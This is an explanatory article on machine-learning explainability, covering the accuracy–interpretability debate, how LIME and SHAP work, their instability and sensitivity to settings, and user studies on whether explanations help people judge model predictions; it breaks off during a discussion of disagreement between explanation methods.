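# Explainability and model power: what LIME and counterfactual explanations reveal, where they mislead, and what transparency costs

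## Black boxes, explanations and what an explanation can cost

Explainability, in machine learning, is the degree to which people can find out why a model produced its output. The question comes up when models help make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, who gets bail or which pupil gets extra tutoring. The people affected want a reason, and so do those who check the decisions. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) write in *Managing explanations*, a paper for financial regulators, that explainability is essential for accountability and consumer trust, but that complex models are often difficult to explain.

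Models of this kind are known as black boxes because people cannot follow the path from input to output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives two possible reasons. The function may be too complicated for anyone to understand, as a deep neural network usually is, or the company that owns it may keep it secret, even if it is simple. Even the builders of a complicated model cannot follow it, while a secret model may be opaque only to outsiders, so a remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

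### Classifiers and how to score them

A classifier is a model that assigns each case to a class, such as "approve" or "refuse". Its builders train it on past cases with known outcomes. For a lender, each past loan is a row of data with features (income, debt, age of the account) and a label (repaid or defaulted). A training algorithm searches for a function that predicts the labels from the features, and the lender applies that function to new applicants. Many classifiers first compute a score, then compare it with a threshold to choose the class.

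With two features, each applicant is a point on a plot, with income on one axis and debt on the other. The classifier approves everyone in some regions and refuses everyone in the rest, and the line between these regions is the decision boundary. With fifty features, the boundary is a surface in fifty dimensions, which nobody can draw. Most of the difficulty of explaining a classifier lies in describing the shape of that surface, either near one point or over the whole space.

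Later sections use an invented lender as an example, with all figures in thousands of euros. The lender approves an applicant if income is at least 40 and debt at most 10, or if income is at least 60, whatever the debt. Its decision boundary therefore has a step, where the required income rises from 40 to 60 once debt exceeds 10. The lender refuses an applicant with an income of 38 and a debt of 12. The applicant sees only the refusal, so to them this simple rule is a black box of the secret kind. The reader knows the rule and can check any explanation of the refusal against it.

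Developers test a classifier on cases they kept out of training, because a model can do well on its training data just by memorising it. The simplest measure of how well it predicts is accuracy, the share of its predictions that are correct. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a model that makes 40 correct predictions and 10 incorrect ones has an accuracy of 80%.

Accuracy can make a model look much better than it is when one class is much more common than the other. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to predict which Portuguese students would fail and which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. A baseline dummy classifier, which ignores the features, reached an accuracy of 0.77 on the students and 0.75 on the houses. The best real models reached 0.89 on each, improvements of only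 0.12 and 0.14.

A second common measure, AUC (area under the curve), does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose that two borrowers who repaid had scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two who defaulted had 0.6 and 0.2. The repayer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a repayer and a defaulter, so the AUC is 0.75. Accuracy on the same four people depends on the lender's threshold. It is 50% if the lender approves scores above 0.5, and 75% if it approves scores above 0.3. Google's *Classification*, a lesson for programmers, recommends AUC for comparing two models as long as the data are roughly balanced.

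### Reading a model, or explaining it afterwards

The first of two routes to an explanation is to build an interpretable model, one whose form is restricted from the start so that people can read how it reaches its output. The standard example is a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions ending in an answer. The example lender's rule fits in a tree with three questions: is income at least 60; if not, is it at least 40; and if so, is debt at most 10? Linear formulas, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, are also interpretable. So are generalised additive models, which add up one curve per feature, so that a reader can plot the effect of age or income on its own.

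Such models are readable to different degrees. Molnar's *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on the subject, applies the phrase "entirely interpretable" only to very short decision trees and very sparse linear formulas, if to anything. A reader can still inspect the coefficients of a regression with hundreds of features one at a time, but hardly anyone could keep the whole model in mind.

The other route leaves the model unchanged and uses a separate method to explain it after training, which is called post-hoc explanation. Many post-hoc methods change the inputs, record how the outputs change, and summarise the pattern, all without examining the model's internals. These methods work on any classifier they can query, including one that belongs to somebody else.

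Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, for instance by ranking features by their average importance. A local explanation concerns one prediction. A refused applicant would naturally ask for a local explanation, since learning that income matters most across all customers is little help if debt led to the refusal. LIME and counterfactual explanations are both local post-hoc methods. LIME fits a small linear formula to the model's behaviour around one input, while a counterfactual explanation gives a changed input that would have produced a different answer. Molnar considers LIME less suitable for justifying high-stakes decisions because it puts a second model on top of the first, whereas a counterfactual uses the original model's own output for the changed input.

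### Does readability cost accuracy?

The statistician Leo Breiman thought that interpretable models generally predict less well than complicated black boxes. Without that difference, there would be little reason to use the black boxes. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) compares single decision trees with random forests, which grow perhaps a hundred trees, each with some randomness in its construction, and take a majority vote. Breiman gave the single tree an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave the forest an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because tracing a vote among a hundred trees is hopeless.

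Breiman based these grades on error rates from ten datasets, and the forest made fewer errors on every one. The error fell from 12.4% to 3.4% on a letter-recognition task and from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast cancer data, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes data. Breiman called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the "Occam dilemma", after the old maxim that simpler is better. He advised aiming for predictive accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards, which is in effect what post-hoc explanation does.

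Rudin, a computer scientist and the best-known advocate of interpretable models, replies that accuracy and interpretability seldom conflict in practice and calls the necessity of a trade-off a myth. When data come in tables with meaningful columns, simple and elaborate classifiers often perform about equally well. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin makes two points against Breiman's argument. First, Breiman's simple models were weak examples: linear formulas and trees from a 1984 procedure that grows a tree by rules of thumb and never searches for the best one. Second, where chance plays a large part in the outcome, as in forecasting ozone levels, many quite different models have nearly the same error, and some of them are likely to be simple. Rudin grants that enormously complex networks dominate where the input settles the answer, as in recognizing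 a chair in a photograph.

The two positions are closer than their slogans suggest. Breiman's own results partly support the reply, since the forest shows large gains on letters and handwritten digits but almost none on diabetes. It also halves the error rate on breast cancer, which fits the reply less well. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, know of no proof that the trade-off exists, whereas mathematicians have proved that certain measures of fairness conflict. They think such a proof faces an obstacle because accuracy is narrowly defined, while interpretability is vague and its meaning shifts with context. They also note that interpretable models have succeeded only in particular settings, chiefly with structured data.

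Bell and colleagues describe two camps that had formed by 2022. People who believed that accuracy and explainability conflict chose a black box when accuracy mattered, while those who believed that the conflict is rare concluded that one should always prefer the interpretable model. Both camps assumed that trees and linear formulas are easier to understand than forests. Bell and colleagues tested that assumption with 168 participants from education and 168 from real estate, who each worked with one black box and one interpretable model. Participants had to predict the model's output for a given student or house and name the feature that most influenced the model's output overall.

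The two groups of models did not differ by a statistically significant margin on either task, and participants rated the interpretable ones as more confusing. When shown a tree diagram, they often just picked the feature at the top. On both problems, the best black box had an accuracy of 0.89 and the best interpretable model 0.88. But tax assessors can inspect only a quarter of the houses, and among the quarter that each model ranked highest, the best black box was right 85% of the time and the best interpretable model 78%. On the student data, the two models tied on this measure.

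The experiment does not establish that black boxes are as easy to understand as trees. Every participant, including those with a black box, saw an overview of the most important features, so nobody worked with a model that came without any explanation. The sessions lasted only about ten minutes, and Bell and colleagues concede that the wording of the second task misled some people. The experiment does show that whether there is a trade-off between accuracy and understanding depends on how one measures each. *Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes the existence of the trade-off as contentious.

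### Three costs under one name

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "trade-off", which covers more than one kind of loss. In *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) argue that a choice between accuracy and explainability is too narrow for finance, and they add regulatory compliance as a third demand. When judging explanations, it helps to separate the losses by who bears them and what evidence would reveal them.

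Breiman and Rudin argue about the loss of predictive performance, which occurs when an interpretable model replaces a black box that predicts better. It harms the people the weaker model misjudges, such as a patient whose diagnosis is missed or a borrower who is refused a loan but would have repaid it. Testing both models on the same unseen cases reveals the loss. A post-hoc explanation cannot cause it, because the model stays the same.

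A post-hoc explanation can give its user a false belief about the model. Many post-hoc methods rely on a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one. The surrogate's fidelity is how closely it matches the original. Rudin points out that a surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about it the other 10%, and that the user cannot tell which cases are wrong. Even a surrogate with high fidelity can mislead, because it can reach the same outputs from different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race carried weight in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, COMPAS does not appear to be linear, and it may not use race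 beyond those correlations. Detecting this kind of error requires comparing the explanation with the model, since test accuracy does not reveal it.

Explanations expose information about a model's decision boundary, which can harm the model's owner and sometimes the people who rely on its decisions. A competitor who collects enough explanations can build a copy of the model, which matters to a firm that charges per prediction. Applicants can also use what they learn. Someone with an income of 45 and a debt of 12 who learns the example lender's rule might pay off 2 of the debt. This is recourse, a real change that earns a better decision. The same person might instead move 2 of the debt to a relative until the loan comes through. The lender would then approve an applicant who is no likelier to repay than before, and its rule would become slightly less accurate with each customer who did the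 same. Measuring the harm from exposure therefore requires observing what people do with explanations. Better explanations increase this harm, because an accurate account of the boundary is more useful than a misleading one to someone who wants to copy the model or game its rule.

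## How LIME works and how it exposed a classifier that looked at snow

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. "Model-agnostic" means the method needs only a model's outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the method and its variants, reports that more than 21,000 papers had cited the 2016 paper by January 2025.

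LIME relies on the fact that even a complicated decision boundary in fifty dimensions can be nearly flat close to a single point. A linear formula that approximates the whole model badly may therefore approximate it fairly well around one case, and the formula's weights can serve as the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can compare that list with medical knowledge about flu. The list applies only to this patient and similar patients.

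### The algorithm

LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise and gives each part an on/off switch. In a text, the parts are the distinct words. In a photograph, they are "super-pixels", connected patches of similar pixels that turn grey when switched off. The model itself may use different features, such as lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Ribeiro and colleagues write x for the original input and x′ for its row of switches, which all start at 1 ("on").

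Next, LIME makes many altered copies of the input. For each copy, it picks a random number, keeps that many randomly chosen parts and switches off the rest. The new row of switches is z′, and the altered text or picture is z. LIME then runs the black box, f, on every z and records the output f(z), for example the probability it assigns to "wolf". LIME uses these outputs as labels to train its surrogate. It doesn't need the true label of an altered photograph, because the surrogate has to match the model whether or not the model is right.

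Copies that resemble the original should count for more, so each receives a weight:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a measure of distance. Ribeiro and colleagues use cosine distance for text, which compares the mix of words, and straight-line distance for images. The width σ determines how quickly the weight falls as distance grows. An unaltered copy has a weight of 1, a copy at distance σ has 0.37, and one at 2σ has 0.02.

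The explanation, ξ(x), is the surrogate that solves this problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

G is the set of surrogates under consideration, and g is one of them. L measures how unfaithful g is to the black box near x, and Ω measures how complex g is. "Argmin" means the g for which the sum of the two is smallest. In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues tested, G contains linear formulas, and L is the weighted sum of squared errors over all the altered copies:

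L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Ω caps the length of the explanation. It is zero if the formula uses at most K features and infinite if it uses more, so the user never gets more than K words or patches.

Trying every combination of K features to find the best one would take too long. LIME therefore uses Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalizes the total size of the weights, which forces many of them to exactly zero. Features enter the formula gradually as the penalty falls, and LIME keeps the K features selected this way. It then refits their weights by weighted least squares without the penalty, because the penalty makes the weights too small. With 5,000 altered copies, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest took less than three seconds on a laptop in 2016. Explaining one image classification by Google's Inception network took about ten minutes.

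To check LIME's fidelity, Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers on book and DVD reviews and limited them to using at most ten words from any one review, so that they knew the correct explanation. LIME recovered more than 90% of the words the classifiers used. This was a fairly easy test, since the classifiers were small decision trees and sparse linear formulas, and people usually want explanations of much more complicated models.

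Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two cases where LIME cannot work. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of patches can explain the label, because the tone belongs to the whole picture. If the model's decision boundary bends sharply even close to x, no linear formula will be faithful there. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the model on the altered copies and showing the result to the user.

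### The lender's refusal, explained by LIME

For tabular data, Knab and colleagues explain, switching a feature off means replacing its value with either a random draw or a fixed reference value. The example lender refused an applicant with an income of 38 and a debt of 12. The reference is an applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 8, whom the lender approves. Two switches allow only four profiles, so random sampling is unnecessary, and two features are too few to need Lasso. The distance is the straight-line distance between rows of switches, so its square is the number of values replaced. With σ = 1, a profile's weight is exp(−number of changes).

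| Income | Debt | Values replaced | Lender's answer (1 = approve) | Weight | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.07 |
| 50 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 38 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.47 |

The weighted least-squares fit is −0.07, plus 0.27 if the reference income replaces the applicant's income, plus 0.27 if the reference debt replaces the applicant's debt. From this, the applicant would learn that their income and debt counted equally against them. That much is correct, since the refusal becomes an approval only if both values change.

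The surrogate is much less reliable as a guide to what the applicant should do. It predicts 0.20 for someone who changes only one value, which looks like progress, but the lender still refuses. For the profile that the lender approves, it predicts 0.47 where the true answer is 1. With a threshold of one half, the surrogate would refuse all four applicants. The lender requires a sufficient income *and* a low debt, while a sum can only add a separate contribution from each. Some error is therefore unavoidable, and it is largest on the approved profile, which has the smallest weight. More samples would not help, because the calculation already includes every possible profile.

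The fit statistic that Ribeiro and colleagues recommend would give some warning here, since the surrogate accounts for only 42% of the weighted variation in the lender's answers. The explanation also omits the lender's other route to approval, an income of 60 with any amount of debt. This omission depends on the choice of reference applicant. With a reference income of 60 or more, income would have received all the weight and debt none.

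### A classifier that read the headers

The lender's rule was known in advance, but LIME is more useful when a model has a flaw that its builders have missed. Ribeiro and colleagues found such a flaw when they trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, using 20 newsgroups, a standard research dataset of posts from online discussion groups. The classifier was right on 94% of the posts held out from training, which would normally be a good reason to trust it.

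LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out posts came from the same collection and had the same headers, so relying on these words raised the classifier's test accuracy. Removing the headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often.

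To measure how much the misleading words hurt accuracy, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject from outside the newsgroups. The classifier was 57.3% accurate on these pages, not much better than guessing. A second version, trained after they had removed many of those words by hand, scored lower on the held-out newsgroup posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by held-out accuracy would have favored the version that did worse on the web pages.

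They then recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Participants saw explanations from both classifiers side by side and chose which would work better in the real world. Most chose correctly, and participants did better when an algorithm picked a varied set of explanations that covered the important words than when the explanations were picked at random. A simpler procedure, which deletes the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changes, also led most people to the better classifier, though LIME did so more often.

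In another test, participants with no training in machine learning marked words that the classifier should ignore. After three rounds, which took each chain of participants just under eleven minutes in total, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages.

This is the strongest practical evidence in the 2016 paper, because nobody had planted the flaw. Ribeiro and colleagues note that many researchers had unknowingly published classifiers with the same weakness, and that participants in an earlier study had looked at many of the mistakes without noticing it. Once visible, the flaw was easy to recognise because "Posting" has no bearing on religion. If the classifier had relied on a plausible word for a bad reason, a list of words might not have revealed the problem.

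### Wolves, huskies and snow

In the better-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

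The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations. Eight were correct. The other two were a wolf without snow, which the classifier labeled a husky, and a husky in snow, which it labeled a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. They then saw the same ten pictures with LIME's explanations, which showed the patches behind each prediction, and answered the same questions. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as a feature the classifier might be using.

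| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Twelve students had suspected the background from the ten predictions alone, though all of them had suggested other patterns too. Explanations raised that number to 25 of 27 and made the students more certain. Three students still trusted the classifier, so at least one of them must have named the snow.

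The experiment shows that LIME can make a crude flaw visible to people with relevant training, but not how often LIME would find a flaw that nobody had planted. The sample was small, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge, and there was no comparison group. Everyone saw the same pictures and answered the same questions twice, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look. *Two4Two* (2021), which presents an artificial image dataset for experiments of this kind, criticises the study for lacking a baseline.

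Colin, Fel and colleagues ran a version of the husky-and-wolf task with control groups in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021). Each of the 242 participants was in one group. Some saw no explanations, some saw heatmaps unrelated to the model, and the rest saw heatmaps from one of six methods that mark the influential parts of a picture. Participants studied the classifier's answers on a few pictures, then predicted its answers on new ones without seeing any explanations. Half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so being able to tell a wolf from a husky didn't help. In the last of three rounds, participants correctly predicted 62.9% of the answers without explanations, 61.4% with irrelevant heatmaps, and 84.1% with Grad-CAM, the best method.

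LIME was not among the six methods, but the result supports the original finding because neither a second look nor the mere presence of a heatmap can explain the improvement. None of the six methods helped when Colin and colleagues gave participants the harder problem of predicting a network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. They suggest that a heatmap shows which part of an image a model uses, but not which feature of that part matters. Snow is obvious once highlighted, but highlighting an ear doesn't show whether its shape, size or colour decided the answer.

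### Catching wrong predictions

In the husky experiment, people judged a model as a whole. A doctor or loan officer using a model usually has to decide whether to follow its prediction in a particular case. The evidence that explanations help with this decision is weaker.

Haag (2026) combined 33 studies in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (XAI stands for explainable AI). People who received predictions with explanations did better than people who worked alone, by 0.52 standard deviations, but most of that gain came from the predictions. Their advantage over people who saw only the predictions was 0.09 standard deviations across 7,706 participants, which places the average person with explanations above about 54% of those without. In the studies with a low risk of bias, the advantage was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect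 was 0.11 for explanations that assign weights to features, as LIME's do, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the difference between types of explanation was not statistically significant.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report a more favourable pattern in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People gained more from the AI when it provided an explanation. But the gain is measured against people working alone, so it includes the benefit of the AI's answers. The pattern also comes from comparing different experiments, which may differ in much more than the explanations, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as exploratory.

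An average over all cases can also hide what happens when the model is wrong. Someone who follows every recommendation will score well with a good model but catch none of its errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separates cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. Adding explanations in ordinary language improved people's decisions about when to rely on the AI by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. But the explanations did not make participants better at spotting errors. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be chance.

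The effect of explanations also seems to depend on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports three studies. People recovered from the AI's errors most often when they had explanations on one task, but least often when they had them on another, though the differences on the second task were not statistically significant.

One possible reason for such mixed results is that an explanation helps people check a prediction but also makes the model seem more competent. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues found signs of both effects in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026). In their experiment, 200 people classified prices with the help of an AI, and some of them also saw local, feature-based explanations. Participants who found the AI more transparent were less likely to abandon a correct judgment for wrong advice. But they also tended to trust the AI's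 competence more and to hold it more responsible for the decision, and both tendencies were associated with adopting more wrong advice.

Experts have the same problem, although some studies of doctors are encouraging. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists reached an accuracy of 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations as well. With the explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Each worked under both conditions, a design that Haag excluded because practice in one condition can carry over into the next. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of the field, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions. Adding heatmaps raised it to only 88.5%, a further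 increase that was not statistically significant. The review also describes a study in which 118 people without medical expertise rated counterfactual explanations higher than LIME's for understanding, trust and satisfaction.

More accurate explanations would not remove the difficulty. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 200 people received explanations of a simulated AI that ranged from 55% to 100% accurate. Fewer people could predict the AI's decisions when the explanations were less accurate. Yet even with fully accurate explanations, only some participants did much better than chance, and some of those who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using.

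Accurate information can even lead people to accept a bad model's errors. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts that every Black man among law graduates will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. Because most candidates pass, the model was 93.7% accurate, slightly below the 94.8% it would have reached by predicting that everyone would pass. The 83 participants each judged eight candidates while seeing the model's predictions. One group saw little more than the candidate's profile and the prediction, a second also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw all of that plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. The information was accurate but didn't reveal the model's rule. The third group accepted 89.3% of the model's errors, compared with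 75.3% in the other two.

Correll and colleagues deliberately left out any measure of which features the model used. For a Black man the model predicted would fail, LIME would probably have listed both race and gender, since changing either one changes the prediction to a pass.

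## One prediction explained a hundred times: how LIME's answers vary

LIME fits its surrogate to randomly altered copies of an input, so two runs on the same prediction can produce different explanations. In their paper *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) measured this variation. They trained a random forest of 500 trees to predict whether breast tumours were malignant, using a standard dataset of 569 tumours with 30 measurements each. The forest was about 95% accurate on tumours held out from training. They then picked one of these tumours at random and ran LIME 100 times on the forest's prediction for it. Each run used 1,000 altered copies and listed the five most important features.

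Only three of the five features LIME listed were the same in every run. The other two varied, and even the three constant features changed order. A doctor who ran LIME once couldn't tell which of the five features might change in another run.

Zhou and colleagues measured the overlap between lists with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features that two lists share by the number that appear in either. For the top feature alone, the index is 1 if two runs agree and 0 if they don't, so the average of 0.61 over 20 runs means that two runs agreed on the most important feature 61% of the time. For the full lists of five, the average was 0.59. The index is 0.67 for lists that share four features and 0.43 for lists that share three, so a typical pair of runs differed by one or two features.

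This patient was a harder case than most. Across 50 patients, the average index was 0.90 for the top feature and 0.80 for all five. LIME was much less consistent on a neural network that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from hospital records. The network takes 25 measurements at each of 24 time points, so LIME chooses from 600 features. Two runs agreed on the top feature only 54% of the time, and the index for all five was 0.34.

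### Why the runs differ, and two repairs

The random copies cause the variation, and Lasso, which LIME uses to select features, amplifies it. At each step, Lasso adds the feature most strongly correlated with what the formula has not yet explained. If two features are nearly tied, the random sample determines which enters first, and that choice affects later ones. Zhou and colleagues show this with a noise-free formula, x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃. Even with 1,000 samples, Lasso picked x₃ before x₂ in about 20% of runs.

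Their method, S-LIME, adds a statistical test to each step. The test checks whether the leading feature would probably still lead the runner-up in a fresh sample. If not, S-LIME calculates how many copies it needs, generates them and starts again. The required number grows with the square of the shortfall, so if the lead is half as large as the test requires, S-LIME needs four times as many copies.

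With at most 10,000 copies, S-LIME chose the same top four features for the cancer patient every time, in the same order. The fifth place still alternated between two features with nearly the same effect. S-LIME needs a limit on the number of copies because two features with exactly equal effects have no correct order, so the test would never pass. It also takes more time because it has to query the black box more often.

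*OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) instead adjusts σ, the width of the neighbourhood. A wide neighbourhood gives steadier results, because points further apart give a more precise estimate of the slope. But a straight line fits a curve less well over a longer stretch, so the surrogate becomes less faithful. The user sets how good the fit must be, and OptiLIME searches for the widest neighbourhood that achieves it.

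Visani and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts the risk of death over 20 years from the health records of 14,407 people. They required the surrogate to account for about 90% of the variation in the model's output. An extra year of age added 3.56 points to a 65-year-old's risk score but 0.79 to a 49-year-old's. The younger person's explanation needed a narrower neighbourhood and was less stable. Each search took about two minutes on a laptop.

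OptiLIME shows the trade-off, but the user still has to choose a point on it. S-LIME makes runs agree at whatever width the user has set, even a bad one.

### The width of the neighbourhood

The example lender shows how much the width, σ, matters. LIME's explanation of the refusal (income 38 and debt 12, against a reference of 50 and 8) used σ = 1. It covered every possible profile, so it had no sampling noise, and any change in the result must come from σ.

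| σ | Weight on each replacement | Surrogate's prediction for the approved profile (true answer: 1) | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 42% |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 61% |

At σ = 0.5, the applicant would conclude that neither income nor debt matters much, and at σ = 2 that both matter a great deal. The explanation at σ = 0.5 correctly reflects that neither replacement alone would reverse the refusal. But the only approved profile is two changes away and gets almost no weight, so the applicant learns nothing useful from the explanation.

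The fit also improves as the neighbourhood widens, the opposite of what Visani and colleagues found. They assume that the model's output changes smoothly near the input, but the lender's answer jumps from 0 to 1. No width raises the fit above 67%, so OptiLIME could not reach a 90% target here.

The same sensitivity appears with real credit data. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, trained a random forest on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features. They first set LIME's width to the median distance between applicants, a common rule of thumb. When they halved it, one in five of LIME's weights changed sign, so a feature that had counted in an applicant's favour now counted against them, or the reverse.

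A wide neighbourhood can lead LIME to explain the model's overall behaviour rather than its behaviour near the case. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, built artificial data in which a decision tree sorts cases into six groups, and a different set of three features determines the label in each group. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one case from each group. For several groups, LIME mostly picked the features the tree uses for sorting, which matter across the whole dataset, and missed those that determine the label within the group. When they drew the altered copies of one of these cases from a range one-tenth as wide, LIME found the right three. They advise users to choose the range deliberately, since each setting reveals something real about the model.

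### When an important feature disappears

*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) uses mathematical analysis to separate the problems that more samples can fix from those they can't. It studies the easiest case, where the black box is itself a linear formula, using a version of LIME for tabular data that divides each feature's range into four bins. A feature's switch is on if the altered value falls in the same bin as the original and off otherwise.

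They proved that, with enough samples, LIME's weights settle close to fixed values proportional to each feature's true slope in the black box. A feature that the model ignores therefore gets a weight of about zero. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so quadrupling the samples halves it. This supports the approach behind S-LIME.

But the factor of proportionality differs between features. Garreau and von Luxburg tested a black box that computes 10x₁ − 10x₂ and ignores eight other features. The two slopes are equal in size, yet LIME gave x₁ a weight of about 11.4 and x₂ a weight of about −4.1. A user who compared the weights would conclude that x₁ matters nearly three times as much as x₂. When the researchers changed the width from 1 to 0.53, the weight on x₂ vanished while x₁ kept a nonzero weight.

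The formula in their theorem explains why. LIME's weight for a feature equals the feature's true slope multiplied by the difference between its average value among copies inside the bin and its average among copies outside it. Both averages use LIME's distance weights, so they shift with the width. At certain widths, the bin sits exactly in the middle of the weighted copies. The high values on one side then cancel the low values on the other, so the two averages are equal and the weight is zero however steep the slope is. Drawing more samples doesn't correct this, because the estimate just settles closer to zero.

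The surrogate also gets the original prediction wrong, even though the black box is linear. It uses only whether each value is in its bin, and its error at the input generally settles at a nonzero value. Garreau and von Luxburg assumed bell-shaped data and left out the penalties that LIME normally uses, so the exact numbers won't carry over to other settings. They expect LIME to behave worse on more complicated models.

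### SHAP: dividing the prediction by a fixed rule

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) has no width to choose. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) based it on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and the amount to divide is the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction when no feature values are known.

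SHAP reveals the features one at a time and records how much the prediction changes when each arrives. The change can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. The share of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all M features, S is any set of features that does not contain i, and v(S) is the model's expected output given only the values of the features in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

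For the refused applicant, the reference applicant's values can replace unknown ones. Before either value is revealed, the lender sees the reference applicant and approves, so v is 1. Revealing the income of 38 reduces v to 0, and revealing the debt afterwards changes nothing. If the debt of 12 is revealed first, it causes the whole drop. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets −0.5, and the two shares add up to −1, the change from approval to refusal.

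Lundberg and Lee proved that only this division meets three conditions: the shares must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get nothing, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. LIME's usual weights break at least one of these conditions. Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's regression produces SHAP values with a particular weighting formula, which is the method KernelSHAP uses.

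SHAP still depends on which values replace the unknown ones. As with LIME, a reference income of 60 would shift the whole attribution to income, giving it −1 and debt 0. Thirty features have more than a billion combinations, so in practice KernelSHAP still has to estimate SHAP values from a sample of them.

### When explanation methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. One described a loan refusal in which one explanation treated a bankruptcy as a reason to refuse the loan and another treated it as a reason not to. The data scientists mostly did not mind if the numerical weights differed, since LIME and SHAP use different scales, but they expected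 the methods to agree on the top features, their order and the direction of their effects.

Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods that use gradients, which measure how sensitive a neural network's output is to small changes in each input. They ran the sampling methods until extra samples made no significant difference, or used far more samples than usual, so sampling noise cannot explain most of the disagreement among the methods.

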